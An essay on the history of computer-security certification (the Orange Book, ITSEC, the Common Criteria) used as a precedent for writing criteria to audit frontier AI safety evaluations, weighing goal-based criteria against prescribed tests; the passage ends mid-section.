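# The Orange Book and the Common Criteria as a precedent for certifying AI safety evaluations

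## The claim about certification, and the terms needed to test it

A frontier AI audit is a third party's check, using non-public information, of a leading AI developer's safety claims. Many of those claims rest on AI safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something that bears on serious harm. Auditors need criteria for judging these evaluations. The people who write the criteria can either set a goal and leave the method of checking open, or specify the test. The question is whether audits will lose rigour if the criteria are goals.

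Governments have faced a similar choice in computer security since 1983, when the US Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. Its international successor, the Common Criteria, is still in use. On one pessimistic reading of that history, certification lost its rigour when its criteria became goals, and audits of frontier AI safety evaluations will lose theirs too unless someone writes detailed test requirements for them. The comparison has already reached the AI industry. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study published by Microsoft, Baker called security standards and testing "at best a partial success" and thought that their failures might foretell those of AI standards.

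### Functionality and assurance

Functionality is what a product's security features do, such as checking a user's identity or controlling who may read a file. Assurance is the grounds for confidence that those features work as claimed. The US National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) illustrated the difference with two painted picnic tables that look identical and seat the same number of people. One is made of pressure-treated lumber and may last longer than the other, which is made of untreated lumber. The paint hides the lumber, so a buyer can judge it less easily than the number of seats.

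Software is harder still to evaluate, because even professional evaluators cannot examine every part of a complex system as closely as they would like, and no set of tests can cover every input its interfaces might receive. Evaluators therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as design documents, development practices, test records and controls over code changes.

As the committee pointed out, identical products could therefore get different assurance ratings. Imagine that one team holds top-secret clearances, works in a guarded building and hands over reams of documentation, while another team builds the same product and does none of this. The second team's product would probably get a much lower rating, although it is no less secure. Assurance describes what an evaluator has reason to believe, so a fall in assurance doesn't prove that products got worse, and a product that survives years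 of attack may have had a poor evaluation.

### Criteria, evaluation, certification and accreditation

Criteria are the published requirements a product has to meet. Evaluation is the process of checking the product against them, and under the Common Criteria it can include analysing the design, testing the features and trying to break in. Certification is the official decision that the product has passed. Accreditation is the approval a laboratory needs before it may evaluate products.

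*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes how different bodies do these jobs under the Common Criteria. The vendor selects and pays a commercial laboratory, which writes a report, and a government body grants the certificate based on that report. In older American usage, as in *Computers at Risk*, "certification" means approving a whole installed system for use in a particular setting, not granting a certificate for a product.

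An assurance level is a grade for how much evidence the evaluators demanded and examined. A product with few features can therefore earn a high level if the evidence for them is strong.

### Running an AI evaluation and auditing one

In a safety evaluation, a tester gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and scores the results. The score depends on how much effort the tester puts into drawing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. This effort is called elicitation, and when it is weak, a dangerous model can look harmless.

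An auditor starts instead with the claim that the developer based on the score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public documents rarely give a test's precise conditions. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the test's conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. An auditor with access to the model's internals, the training process, governance records and staff can investigate all of this.

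Brundage and colleagues define four terms. Verification is confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An assessment involves either or both, and an audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party that gives others assurance. An auditor may well run its own tests, but only as part of the audit. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose also cover matters well beyond safety evaluations, such as information security and models that a company uses only internally.

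In computer security, "evaluation" means an outside examination of a product, whereas in AI it means a test of a model, often run by the developer. An AI safety evaluation is therefore closest to a security vendor's own testing, and an AI audit is closest to a security laboratory's evaluation. The match is fairly close, because the techniques listed in the Common Criteria include analysing a developer's tests and results as well as independent testing.

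Brundage and colleagues also apply graded assurance to AI. Their four AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at level 1 and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The levels grade the evidence about a model, so a dangerous model could receive a high level if its dangers were thoroughly documented.

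### Goals and prescribed tests

A goal-based criterion specifies the required result and leaves the method of checking to the assessor or the company. A prescribed test fixes the procedure, the conditions and the passing result. A product can be subject to both kinds of requirement, as the cap on an aspirin bottle sold in the United States is.

The goal stands among the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging*: the package must be "significantly difficult for children under 5 years of age to open", within a reasonable time, and not difficult for normal adults to use. If the rule stopped there, one manufacturer might ask an engineer for an opinion and another might hand the bottle to a few toddlers. It goes on to prescribe a test, which runs like this:

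- The tester recruits 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, in fixed proportions by age, and seats them in pairs in a familiar place such as their nursery school.
- Each child gets an identical package and a scripted request to open it, with up to five minutes to try.
- The tester then opens another package in front of any pair in which a child has not succeeded, at normal speed and without explaining how, and allows five more minutes. Children who have not tried their teeth hear that they may.
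- At least 85 percent of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80 percent over the full ten minutes.

The protocol also has a rule for borderline results. A package passes the first five minutes if three or fewer of the 50 children open it and fails if eleven or more do. If four to ten open it, the tester recruits another 50 children, up to a total of 200. According to *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, a guidance page from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, anyone who follows the protocol may run the test, and the agency does not accept alternative tests.

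The advantage is that two testers who distrust each other should reach much the same answer, and a manufacturer gains nothing by shopping around for a more lenient method. But the test covers less than the goal, which concerns all children under five. Nobody in the panel is older than 51 months, so the children who are presumably best at opening bottles are not tested.

One requirement in the same regulation is a goal-based criterion with no such test. The cap must keep working for the number of openings customary for a package of its size, and a manufacturer may show this by "appropriate technical evaluation" of wear, stress and similar factors. The manufacturer has to argue that its evaluation is appropriate.

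For AI, a goal-based criterion might require a developer to establish whether its model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. A prescribed test would specify the questions, the tools, the number of attempts and the score at which the developer has to act.

People distrust goal-based criteria largely because of vendors' incentives. Murdoch and colleagues point out that a vendor that chooses its own laboratory tends to want one that asks fewer questions. If the criteria don't list steps, nobody can show that the laboratory skipped one. But Spencer (2023), in *Assurance by Principle*, welcomed Principles Based Assurance, a new British model for judging product security, because it relies on explicit, goal-based arguments. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to follow a standardised process but would let auditors choose their methods and change the scope as problems emerge.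 They fear that auditing could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. A fixed test suits bottle caps because they change slowly, but it is less clear that one suits AI models.

### Specificity and depth

"Rigour" here can mean specificity, which is how exactly the criteria fix what the evaluator does, or depth, which is how far the evaluator looks into the product. The child test is very specific but has almost no depth, since the tester never needs to see a drawing of the cap. An evaluation in which an experienced engineer takes the cap apart without instructions has a lot of depth but almost no specificity.

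The Common Criteria lists three ways in which evaluation effort can grow. Scope is how much of the product the evaluator covers, depth is how much design and implementation detail the evaluator examines, and rigour, in a narrower sense than usual, is how structured and formal the work is. All three describe the evaluator's work, whereas specificity describes the criteria, so more specific criteria need not increase an evaluation's scope, depth or rigour.

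*Computers at Risk* describes a mistake that shows why depth matters in an evaluation. Some early systems attached passwords to files instead of to users. Anyone testing the password prompt would have found that it worked. But the system could not distinguish between people who shared a file's password, so individuals could not properly be held accountable for what they did. An evaluator who read the design would probably have caught this.

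Present-day criteria can combine high specificity with modest depth. The ND iTC (2025), a group of companies, laboratories, academics and government agencies, writes the Common Criteria requirements for network devices such as routers. To check a device's logs, the evaluator must trigger every type of event listed in a table and compare each record with the format in the manual. The product fails if the evaluator cannot successfully complete even one prescribed activity, apart from rare exceptions that the certification body must approve.

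The search for unknown flaws is more limited. The developer must fix a confirmed flaw that an attacker with "Basic Attack Potential", the lowest level on the scale, could exploit. A flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit may stay in the product, with a note in an unpublished report. An evaluator who suspects a flaw may ask for detailed design information, but if the developer objects that the request goes beyond the level of the evaluation, the certification body decides.

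Gerald Krummeck, who headed a German evaluation laboratory, expected evaluations to become shallower as requirements became more specific. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Krummeck accused some of the scheme's managers of trying to write requirements so exact that evaluators could follow them like robots. Krummeck argued that products of the same type differ too much for that and that an evaluation reduced to a checklist has no value, comparing the situation to that of a doctor who may diagnose only the diseases on a list. Krummeck was concerned that the scheme was lowering assurance in the name of objectivity and repeatability.

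Krummeck had a stake in this, because laboratories like that one sold the expert judgement that the new approach made less important. A reader replied in the comments that the old evaluations cost so much and took so long that certificates went to products no longer on sale. The same reader said that vulnerability analysis was the one area where the new approach made no compromise, which implies that it made compromises everywhere else. Both sides therefore accepted that the scheme was giving up some depth, but disagreed about whether quicker, more uniform results were worth it.

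The proposed remedy, detailed test requirements for AI audits, would increase specificity, but it would add depth only if the tests required auditors to examine more than the results. A rule could specify every question and passing score in an evaluation without requiring an auditor to check how hard the developer had tried to elicit the model's abilities.

### Three propositions

The claim about certification joins three propositions, which can stand or fall separately:

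1. The Orange Book kept assurance apart from functionality. This gives the story of decline its starting point.
2. The Common Criteria lost rigour because its Protection Profiles, the documents that state security requirements for a type of product, stated objectives. It is not enough here that rigour fell. The objectives must have been the cause, and not, for example, the vendors' power to choose their laboratories.
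3. Audits of frontier AI safety evaluations would follow the same path if their criteria are goals. This depends on how closely AI auditing resembles product certification, and on how the AI rules now in force word their criteria.

The first proposition needs correcting because the Orange Book distinguished assurance from functionality but rated both on a single scale. The second needs qualifying because, since about 2009, many Protection Profiles have prescribed tests in more detail while evaluators have examined products less deeply. During this period, the US scheme switched from assurance levels to Protection Profiles, as NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* glossary entry notes.

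## The Orange Book, 1979 to 1998: one scale for features and assurance

The Orange Book began as an answer to a military problem. In the 1960s computers started to serve many users at once, and the US armed forces wanted to keep classified files on machines that people without the right clearance also used. No existing system could do this safely. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount that a panel advising the Air Force reported in 1972 that "tiger teams", which try to break into systems to test their security, had succeeded every time. The panel thought the lack of secure systems was costing the Air Force $100 million a year.

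For most of the 1970s the Air Force and the Defense Department's research agency paid contractors to build secure operating systems. Late in the decade the department decided instead to publish criteria and rate the products that computer companies were already selling. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) attributes the change to Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Vendors disliked the idea of ratings, but less than the idea of building to government specifications. Lipner had worked on the Air Force projects and reviewed the Orange Book before publication.

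### From eight scales to one

The idea of grading features and assurance separately is older than the Orange Book. At a National Bureau of Standards workshop in 1978, a panel proposed eight scales for rating a system, but no method of evaluation. Schaefer lists the scales in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*. Four measured assurance, in hardware, in software, in development and testing, and in operation and maintenance. The other four measured protection. One of these, for example, rated how finely a system could grant access, from whole devices at the low end to single data values at the high end. A system could do well on one scale and badly on another, and the steps on different scales were not directly comparable.

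Walker then asked MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, to develop the panel's ideas. In *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, Nibaldi (1979) sorted the relevant properties into three groups: policy (the rules about who may use what), mechanism (the hardware and software that enforce the rules) and assurance. But Nibaldi ranked systems on a single scale of seven levels, from 0 to 6. A system received the highest level whose requirements it met in full, even if parts of it qualified for a higher one.

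The upper levels mostly required better evidence. Level 3 required clearly structured protection software, level 4 a mathematical proof that the design obeyed the security policy, and level 5 a proof that the program matched the design. Level 6 required analysis of the machine code, which Nibaldi thought would not be feasible in the 1980s. But the levels also added required features. Level 4 required a system to restart with its data in a consistent state after a hardware error, so a system with a fully proven design but no such recovery would have stayed at level 3.

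Nibaldi deliberately left many methods open, concentrating on "what must be accomplished" to leave room for innovation. A developer could verify a design by any technique comparable to the accepted one, and could provide the protection in hardware or software. Schaefer, who later helped to design the Orange Book, called Nibaldi's criteria "descriptive, rather than prescriptive". Four years before the Orange Book appeared, its forerunner already had a single scale and stated many of its requirements as goals.

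### What each class added

In 1981 the Department of Defense set up a Computer Security Center within the National Security Agency, where Sheila Brand directed the writing of the criteria. The first public draft came out in May 1982 and the finished book in August 1983. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as a military standard.

A few terms recur in its classes. Under discretionary access control, users decide who else may use the files they control. Under mandatory access control, the system compares a label on the file, such as "secret", with the user's clearance, and the user cannot overrule the result. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that the protection depends on. A covert channel is a way for one program to leak information to another against the rules. For example, one program could send a signal by filling the disk and emptying it again, and a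 second program could read the signal by checking whether it can create a file. "Formal" means expressed in mathematics.

| Class | Main features added | Main assurance added |
|---|---|---|
| D, Minimal Protection | None | None; for products that fail every higher class |
| C1, Discretionary Security Protection | Login; user control over the sharing of files | Tests that the features work and have no obvious bypass |
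| C2, Controlled Access Protection | Access control down to the single user; an audit log; clearing of reused storage | A search for obvious flaws |
| B1, Labeled Security Protection | Labels on data; mandatory access control | Analysis of design documents and code; a model of the security policy, which may be informal |
| B2, Structured Protection | Mandatory control over all resources; a trusted path for logging in; separate operator and administrator functions | A formal policy model; a modular trusted computing base; a search for covert storage channels; control over changes to the code |
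| B3, Security Domains | Lists of users barred from a file; automatic alerts; safe recovery after a failure | A trusted computing base simple enough to analyse; a search for covert timing channels too; no design flaws found in testing |
| A1, Verified Design | None | A formal design specification, checked against the policy model; formal analysis of covert channels; secure delivery to customers |

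Each class includes the requirements of the classes below it. The Orange Book doesn't separate the two columns as neatly. It lists recovery after a failure and the separation of operators from administrators under assurance, although both are things a system does. It uses "operational assurance" for features and design choices that stop anyone from getting round the security policy while the system runs. "Life-cycle assurance" covers testing, specification and control over changes, which is closer to what assurance usually means today.

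### Two kinds of requirement, one rating

In the Orange Book's preface, the Department of Defense distinguished "specific security feature requirements" from "assurance requirements", and the introduction calls them "two distinct sets". But an evaluated product received only one rating, and it had to meet every requirement of both kinds to earn that rating.

The single scale could produce odd ratings. If a company had mathematically proved the design of its operating system but had not put security labels on files, the product could not have been rated above C2. A product with every B3 feature but only the evidence needed for C2 would also have been rated C2. A buyer comparing the two ratings could not have told which product had the stronger evidence behind it.

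Only the last step of the scale, from B3 to A1, raises assurance alone. A1 systems are "functionally equivalent" to B3 systems, with no new architectural features or policy requirements, and differ in the analysis behind them. The step from C1 to C2 mainly adds features, including audit logs, finer access control and the clearing of storage, but adds little to the testing. The Orange Book acknowledges this change along the scale, stating that security mechanisms characterise the systems in division C and the lower part of division B, while systems higher up owe their security more to their design and structure.

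The Orange Book's rationale for tying features to assurance is that risk grows with the range of secrets on a machine and the range of clearances among its users, and that assurance has to grow with risk. A military computer that holds top-secret files and serves people with lower clearances needs labels to keep those people from the files, and strong evidence that the labels work. A single rating of one letter and one digit was convenient for the military because it covered both.

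The scheme suited other customers less well. Looking back on the book's thirtieth anniversary in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, Daniel Faigin (2013) thought its combinations of features and assurance had been chosen carefully but suited only monolithic operating systems. He wrote that a system that handles several levels of secrecy needs high assurance, but "high assurance doesn't demand" such a system. A bank might have wanted a thoroughly analysed product without military labels, and no class described one. This complaint later helped bring about separate ratings for features and assurance.

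The Orange Book therefore kept assurance apart from functionality in its vocabulary but not in its ratings.

### Security testing from C1 to A1

The wording of the security testing clause left much to the people who applied it. Every class from C1 upwards requires tests to show that the security features work as the product's documentation claims. Testing at C1 must also establish that an unauthorised user has no obvious way to defeat those features. C2 adds "a search for obvious flaws" that would let someone break the separation between resources or get at the audit records or login data.

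B1 requires much deeper work. A team that thoroughly understands the product must analyse its design documents, source code and object code (the machine-readable version of the program). The team aims to find every flaw that would let a program outside the trusted computing base read, change or delete data against the rules. The developer must remove or neutralise the flaws found, and the team then retests the product.

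B2 requires the trusted computing base to be "relatively resistant to penetration", and B3 and A1 drop the word "relatively". For both, testers must find no design flaws and "no more than a few correctable implementation flaws", and there must be "reasonable confidence that few remain". The main difference in testing is that A1 must show that the trusted computing base matches a formal specification of the design, while a descriptive specification is enough at B3.

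At C2, then, the evaluator decides which flaws count as obvious. At A1 the evaluator decides how many flaws are "a few", how long to attack a system before calling it resistant, and when confidence has become reasonable. These are goal-based criteria. A guideline at the back of the book narrows the choice by describing the minimum effort that the government's own teams put in:

| Division | Team | Attacks the team designs itself | Hands-on testing | Duration |
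|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | At least 2 people with bachelor's degrees in computer science or the equivalent | At least 5 | At least 20 hours | 1 to 3 months |
| B | At least 2 with bachelor's and 1 with a master's | At least 15 | At least 30 hours per person | 2 to 4 months |
| A | At least 1 with a bachelor's and 2 with master's | At least 25 | At least 50 hours per person | 3 to 6 months |

The team must also rerun the developer's tests and take the developer's course on the system's internals. Under these rules, nobody could award an A1 after a week's work. But the guideline specifies how much to test, not what to test. Two teams could each design 25 attacks with none in common, and one might find a hole that the other missed. By contrast, the rules for testing child-resistant bottle caps set how many opened bottles are too many.

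Some other parts of the Orange Book are much more exact. The B1 rule for mandatory access control is close to a formula: a program may read a file only if its own classification is at least as high as the file's, and may write to a file only if its classification is no higher. The book also gives figures for covert channels. It rates a leak of more than 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and a leak of less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. The book is fairly specific about features but much less specific about how to test them. It makes up for this by requiring deeper evaluation, in which evaluators had to read the code of anything from B1 upwards.

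Certification included objectives from the start. The Department of Defense grouped the Orange Book's requirements under three "control objectives", covering security policy, accountability and assurance, and defined such an objective as a "statement of intent". Goals alone, then, are not enough to ruin a certification scheme. More detailed advice on testing came slowly. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation in Trusted Systems* (1993) appeared ten years after the first edition of the criteria.

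### The examples that disappeared

The draft of May 1982 had offered vendors another kind of guidance. According to Lipner, its description of each class included examples of systems, some real and some only planned, that ought to qualify. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, gave a similar list in a speech that month:

- C1: most mature commercial operating systems, such as Unix.
- C2: RACF, ACF2 and Top Secret, three packages that added access controls to IBM's MVS mainframe system.
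- B1: a version of Honeywell's GCOS 3 modified for the military. On this class the draft itself spoke only of adding mandatory controls to a mature operating system.
- B2: the version of Multics, an operating system that grew out of research at MIT, in use at an Air Force computing centre in the Pentagon.
- B3: the more secure version of Multics that the Air Force would have had if it had not cancelled the project.
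- A1: several systems that had come out of government research, among them Honeywell's SCOMP.

The next drafts and the final book omitted the examples. Lipner thinks their absence "forced (or enabled)" evaluators to interpret the requirements without reference to any real system. An example can settle questions that a definition leaves open, because a vendor or an evaluator can compare a new product with it. Examples are also risky in a standard. The B3 example was a system that did not exist, and the Center had not yet formally evaluated any of the others.

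The requirements for B1 also changed between drafts. Nibaldi's scale had required a system with labels to stop programs from copying secret information into files that people with lower clearances could read. The 1982 draft of B1 required the labels but not this protection, and the final book restored it. The writers apparently did this so that application programmers would face the same rules at B1 as at higher classes, but nobody seems to have recorded the reason at the time. The Center's staff called B1 "training wheels" because they expected vendors to practise on it and then move to higher classes.

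### How government evaluators applied the text

Most vendors had product security staff, many of whom had attended the government's seminars or discussed the ideas with its experts. They thought they knew what the evaluators wanted. But IBM's RACF, which the draft had given as an example of a C2 product, received only a C1 rating when its evaluation finished in 1984.

Lipner found no document giving the reason, but discussion at the time centred on object reuse, the requirement that new files not contain remnants of deleted ones. IBM's engineers believed that clearing the storage would slow the system down too much. ACF2, a competing product, did clear it and earned a C2 rating at about the same time. Lipner thinks reading the book should have alerted IBM to the problem. The requirement was clear on this point, but the example was misleading. If it had stayed in the book, IBM could have used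 it to argue for a rating that its product did not deserve under the written requirements.

Other disputes arose because the text was unclear. From C1 upwards, a system has to control access to "named objects (e.g., files and programs)". Vendors and evaluators argued about whether this included the channels through which running programs exchange messages, and whether a C2 or B1 system could contain any objects outside its access controls and audit log. They also disagreed about how far login and auditing should apply to the machine-room operators, who had physical access to the computer, disks and printouts anyway. Lipner traces these disputes to the fact that the people who wrote the Orange Book had worked together on military projects for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people had to apply what they wrote.

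By the mid-1980s evaluators were also demanding fuller design documents, even at C2 and B1, because they said they could not otherwise understand a product well enough to judge it. The class requirements for C2 design documentation are brief: a description of the manufacturer's philosophy of protection, an explanation of how the product carries it out, and a description of the interfaces between any modules. Companies whose documentation was incomplete or out of date hired people to write more to satisfy the evaluators, and these documents did not guide the programmers who built the product.

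The vendors' grievance was reasonable, because the demand went beyond what the book asked for under C2, but they had had some warning. An appendix on the evaluation process in the 1985 edition says that the vendor must supply "complete design documentation, source code" and access to staff who can answer detailed questions.

Vendors of unusual products had a particularly hard time. A former vendor employee told Lipner about a distributed system that enforced its access rules from a dedicated microcomputer running only evaluated software. The system controlled access in an unorthodox way, and the evaluators made the company build an extra tool to report users' access rights in a form the evaluators could follow. They also insisted that a computer used only for administration isolate its trusted software from other programs, although no untrusted program or user could reach it. The employee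 thought the evaluators "made up" an interpretation when a product did not match their idea of how such things should work. The National Research Council similarly criticized the process in 1991 for not rewarding vendors for security that went beyond the specific requirements or did not literally answer them.

From 1985, evaluators and vendors debated such questions on an electronic forum hosted on the Center's Multics computer. By 2000 the forum had accumulated more than 2,500 entries. Most were technical, but some exchanges in the 1980s were adversarial. One entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The Center eventually created a formal process for issuing interpretations, but vendors found it opaque and one-sided.

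The Department of Defense had foreseen part of this. The Orange Book authorised evaluation teams to make "any necessary interpretations" of the criteria for the product they were evaluating, and its preface said that the feature requirements might need interpreting for unusual systems. The preface also said that the assurance requirements would apply everywhere "without special interpretation". The arguments over design documents suggest that this prediction was too optimistic.

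In nearly all of these disputes, the evaluators used open wording to ask more of vendors. They worked for the government or for research centres it funded, and a vendor who disliked their interpretation could not take the product to another laboratory, as vendors later could under the Common Criteria. The disputes suggest that loosely worded criteria don't always make evaluation lax, and that their effect depends heavily on who interprets them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Lipner's examples come largely from the vendors' side, and vendors had little reason to complain when an evaluator let something pass.

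### 76 evaluations in fifteen years

The Center expected vendors to get their existing products through C2 quickly, add labels to reach B1, and then begin what it regarded as the real work, at B2 and above. Lipner gives the number of evaluations completed in each year:

| Year | Evaluations | Year | Evaluations | Year | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 3 | 1989 | 3 | 1994 | 17 |
| 1985 | 2 | 1990 | 4 | 1995 | 11 |
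| 1986 | 3 | 1991 | 4 | 1996 | 4 |
| 1987 | 2 | 1992 | 6 | 1997 | 6 |
| 1988 | 3 | 1993 | 5 | 1998 | 3 |

These evaluations add up to 76, but they cover fewer products, because several products were evaluated in successive versions. There were 32 evaluations at C2 and 28 at B1. Only 15 reached B2 or higher, with six at B2, five at B3 and four at A1. The remaining evaluation was RACF's, at C1.

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, and one secure network product had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. The other twelve ratings at those levels came later, presumably for new versions of existing products and projects already under way, since according to Lipner nobody was starting new systems for these classes by then.

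In the late 1980s the Center set a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required government agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, in the hope that guaranteed demand would persuade vendors to have their products evaluated. Lipner believes the policy worked, partly because most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so agencies could hardly buy a commercial one that had not been evaluated. But the Center completed just six evaluations across all classes in 1992, and the surge came later, with 28 of the 76 completed in 1994 and 1995.

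A participant who commented on Faigin's retrospective was harsher, and thought the slogan had done nothing to deliver assurance through evaluated products. Both opinions may be right, because C2 is mainly a set of features. Passwords, audit logs and file permissions spread through the industry, while the evidence behind a C2 rating amounted to functional testing and a search for obvious flaws. The government pushed everyone towards a class near the bottom of a combined scale, which added many security features but little assurance.

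### Why few customers wanted the upper classes

The market for the higher classes never appeared. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it, and no major vendor attempted an evaluation at that level again. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it to a security consultancy founded by Steve Walker. MacKenzie and Pottinger likewise conclude that the dynamics of the market for secure computing undercut efforts to produce high-assurance systems.

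One reason was that mandatory access control could be maddening to use. Schaefer had seen this around 1970 with ADEPT-50, an early time-sharing system the military used during the Vietnam War. The system gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened in that session, and restricted access to people allowed to see all of those files. After a while the list of permitted readers often shrank to the user alone, and sometimes even the user could not reopen the file.

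Later rules avoided only some of these problems. Lipner describes a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military messages in which a system based on the leading mathematical model of mandatory security was almost unusable for email between people with different clearances. To make such systems practical, developers had to exempt certain "trusted" programs from the rules, and every exemption weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure. Most commercial customers did not want mandatory controls.

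Sales figures can't show whether customers cared about assurance, because the Orange Book combined it with features in a single rating. Anyone who wanted a product with a B2 level of analysis also had to take the labels and restrictions that came with it. Some customers probably rejected the features and others the cost of the evidence. Faigin suspected, plausibly, that assurance was unpopular in its own right, because customers don't pay for something they cannot see and because the required design methods went against commercial practice.

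### Failure or hidden success

Lipner judges overall that "the negatives appear to outweigh the positives". Lipner sees little but failure if the aim was a good supply of high-assurance systems with mandatory controls. In 2014 the only one of the high-rated products still on sale was a descendant of SCOMP. The book had also led researchers and vendors into what Lipner calls "blind alleys", including formal models of mandatory security, excessive documentation, and access controls that customers never used. Among the positives, Lipner counts vendors' greater awareness of security, the precedent of governments evaluating commercial products, and the international cooperation that eventually followed.

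Lipner had a vendor's view of these events. Lipner reviewed the criteria while working for Digital Equipment, which later cancelled its high-security product, and went on to lead Microsoft's programme for building security into software during development. That career might have inclined Lipner to doubt the value of outside inspection. But Lipner had also helped bring about the Orange Book, so the verdict is partly a criticism of Lipner's own early work.

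Several other participants remember the period more fondly. One commenter on Faigin's post, who took part from about 1982 to 1990, agreed that the evaluation process was "essentially a failure" when judged by the products evaluated. There were few of them, they came to market years late, and most were rated only in configurations too limited for real use. The same commenter still called the book a tremendous success because it spread knowledge about security from a small government circle to the companies that made most of the world's computers. Evaluation teams spread this knowledge first, and engineers then took it with them when they changed jobs. Faigin gives the example of Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows, which Microsoft gave stronger security than its other systems partly because of the pressure for C2.

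Another commenter pointed to the openness of the process. The National Security Agency was used to working in secret with selected companies, but it published these criteria and discussed possible weaknesses with outsiders. A closed scheme would have had far less influence. Not everyone in the discussion was impressed by the Orange Book.

Lipner and the book's admirers agree that the scheme produced few useful evaluated products, and disagree mainly about what would have happened without it. The commenter who spoke of success was sure that market pressure would never have improved products so much. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the same features anyway, and whether the improvements justified the burden of the evaluators' interpretations. Neither can point to a comparable industry that had no Orange Book. The Windows NT example is the most specific evidence for the favourable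 view, though even Faigin describes the C2 campaign as only one of several influences.

Chuck Menk, another participant in the discussion, claimed that moving away from the Orange Book's rigour had weakened computer security "forever". His view is close to the pessimistic history of certification. The lost rigour was probably the depth of the evaluators' work. They read source code from B1 upwards and checked formal specifications at A1, a class that only four of the 76 evaluations reached. The loss cannot have been one of detailed test requirements, because the Orange Book had few of them.

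## Separate ratings for features and assurance, 1989 to 1999

The National Computer Security Center, which ran the Orange Book evaluations, did not evaluate products from foreign vendors. The National Research Council thought this policy had encouraged other countries to write their own criteria. Germany and Britain each published a set in 1989, and both separated a product's features from the evidence that they worked.

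### The German and British criteria, and ITSEC

The German criteria rated each product's features and assurance independently. The British Department of Trade and Industry went further and proposed criteria with no fixed bundles. These criteria defined security controls, security objectives and a "claims language", in which a vendor could state how its product used the controls to achieve the objectives.

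France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom then combined their work in the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), known as ITSEC. The version the National Research Council examined was a draft from 1990 with ten functionality classes. F1 to F5 corresponded roughly to the features of the Orange Book's classes C1 to B3. A1 needed no class of its own because it adds no features to B3. The other five covered matters that the Orange Book had mostly left out:

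- F6: integrity of data and programs, meaning protection against improper changes
- F7: availability of the system
- F8: integrity of data in communication
- F9: confidentiality of data in communication
- F10: network security, covering both confidentiality and integrity

A product could combine one of F1 to F5 with any selection from F6 to F10. With six passing assurance levels, this allowed 960 possible ratings, compared with six in the Orange Book. The final version gave the classes new names, from F-C1 to F-DX, and offered them only as examples. The sponsor, usually the vendor, could adopt one of them or specify the product's security functions individually.

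The assurance levels were compulsory, and each included the requirements of the levels below it. The last column gives the Orange Book class that each ITSEC level was meant to match when a product also had the corresponding features.

| Level | What it added | Orange Book class |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing; assurance is inadequate | D |
| E1 | A Security Target; an informal description of the architecture; tests that the functions work | C1 |
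| E2 | An informal description of the detailed design; evidence of the developer's tests; control over changes; an approved way of distributing the product | C2 |
| E3 | Evaluation of the source code or hardware drawings for the security mechanisms, and of the evidence that the developer tested them | B1 |
| E4 | A formal model of the security policy; a semiformal specification of the functions and design | B2 |
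| E5 | A close match between the detailed design and the source code or drawings | B3 |
| E6 | A formal specification of the functions and architecture, consistent with the policy model | A1 |

These levels graded only what ITSEC calls correctness, meaning whether the developer built the security functions properly. Evaluators also had to assess effectiveness, meaning whether the functions would achieve the product's security objectives. They considered whether the functions suited their purpose and worked together, and whether someone could set the product up insecurely while reasonably believing it was secure. The effectiveness requirements were the same at every level, but evaluators applied them using the documents required for that level. An evaluator looking for vulnerabilities at E3 could therefore consult source code that an evaluator at E1 would not have.

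ITSEC let the sponsor choose the objectives and the functions to meet them, but called its assurance requirements a compulsory "security checklist". Some of these requirements distinguished between three verbs. Where a document had to "state" something, the sponsor only had to give the facts. To "describe" it, the sponsor also had to list the relevant characteristics, and to "explain" it, the sponsor had to add justifications. Higher levels used the more demanding verbs.

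At every level above E1, the evaluator mainly checked tests and analysis that the sponsor supplied. The evaluator ran further tests to audit those results, fill gaps and investigate vulnerabilities. ITSEC compares this role to that of an external financial auditor, who uses a company's own records but must remain independent and questioning.

UC Davis' *Evaluating Systems*, a set of slides for a computer security course, reports that many people considered ITSEC evaluations weaker than the American ones. One or two people usually wrote a vendor's Security Target, and no official review assessed its quality. Critics worried that evaluators checked whether a product met its claims but not whether the claims made sense. ITSEC's effectiveness criteria did require evaluators to check whether a product's security functions suited the threats it faced, so if the critics were right, evaluators were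 not applying the criteria properly. According to the slides, the Orange Book process also required a technical review board to approve each part of an evaluation before the next began, while ITSEC had no comparable panel.

### The argument over bundling

The National Research Council presented arguments for and against bundled criteria in 1991, while the Europeans were still revising ITSEC. Bundles help evaluators, because a team that evaluates many products for the same rating learns from each one and works faster on the next. With unbundled criteria, each vendor might present a set of features that nobody had evaluated before.

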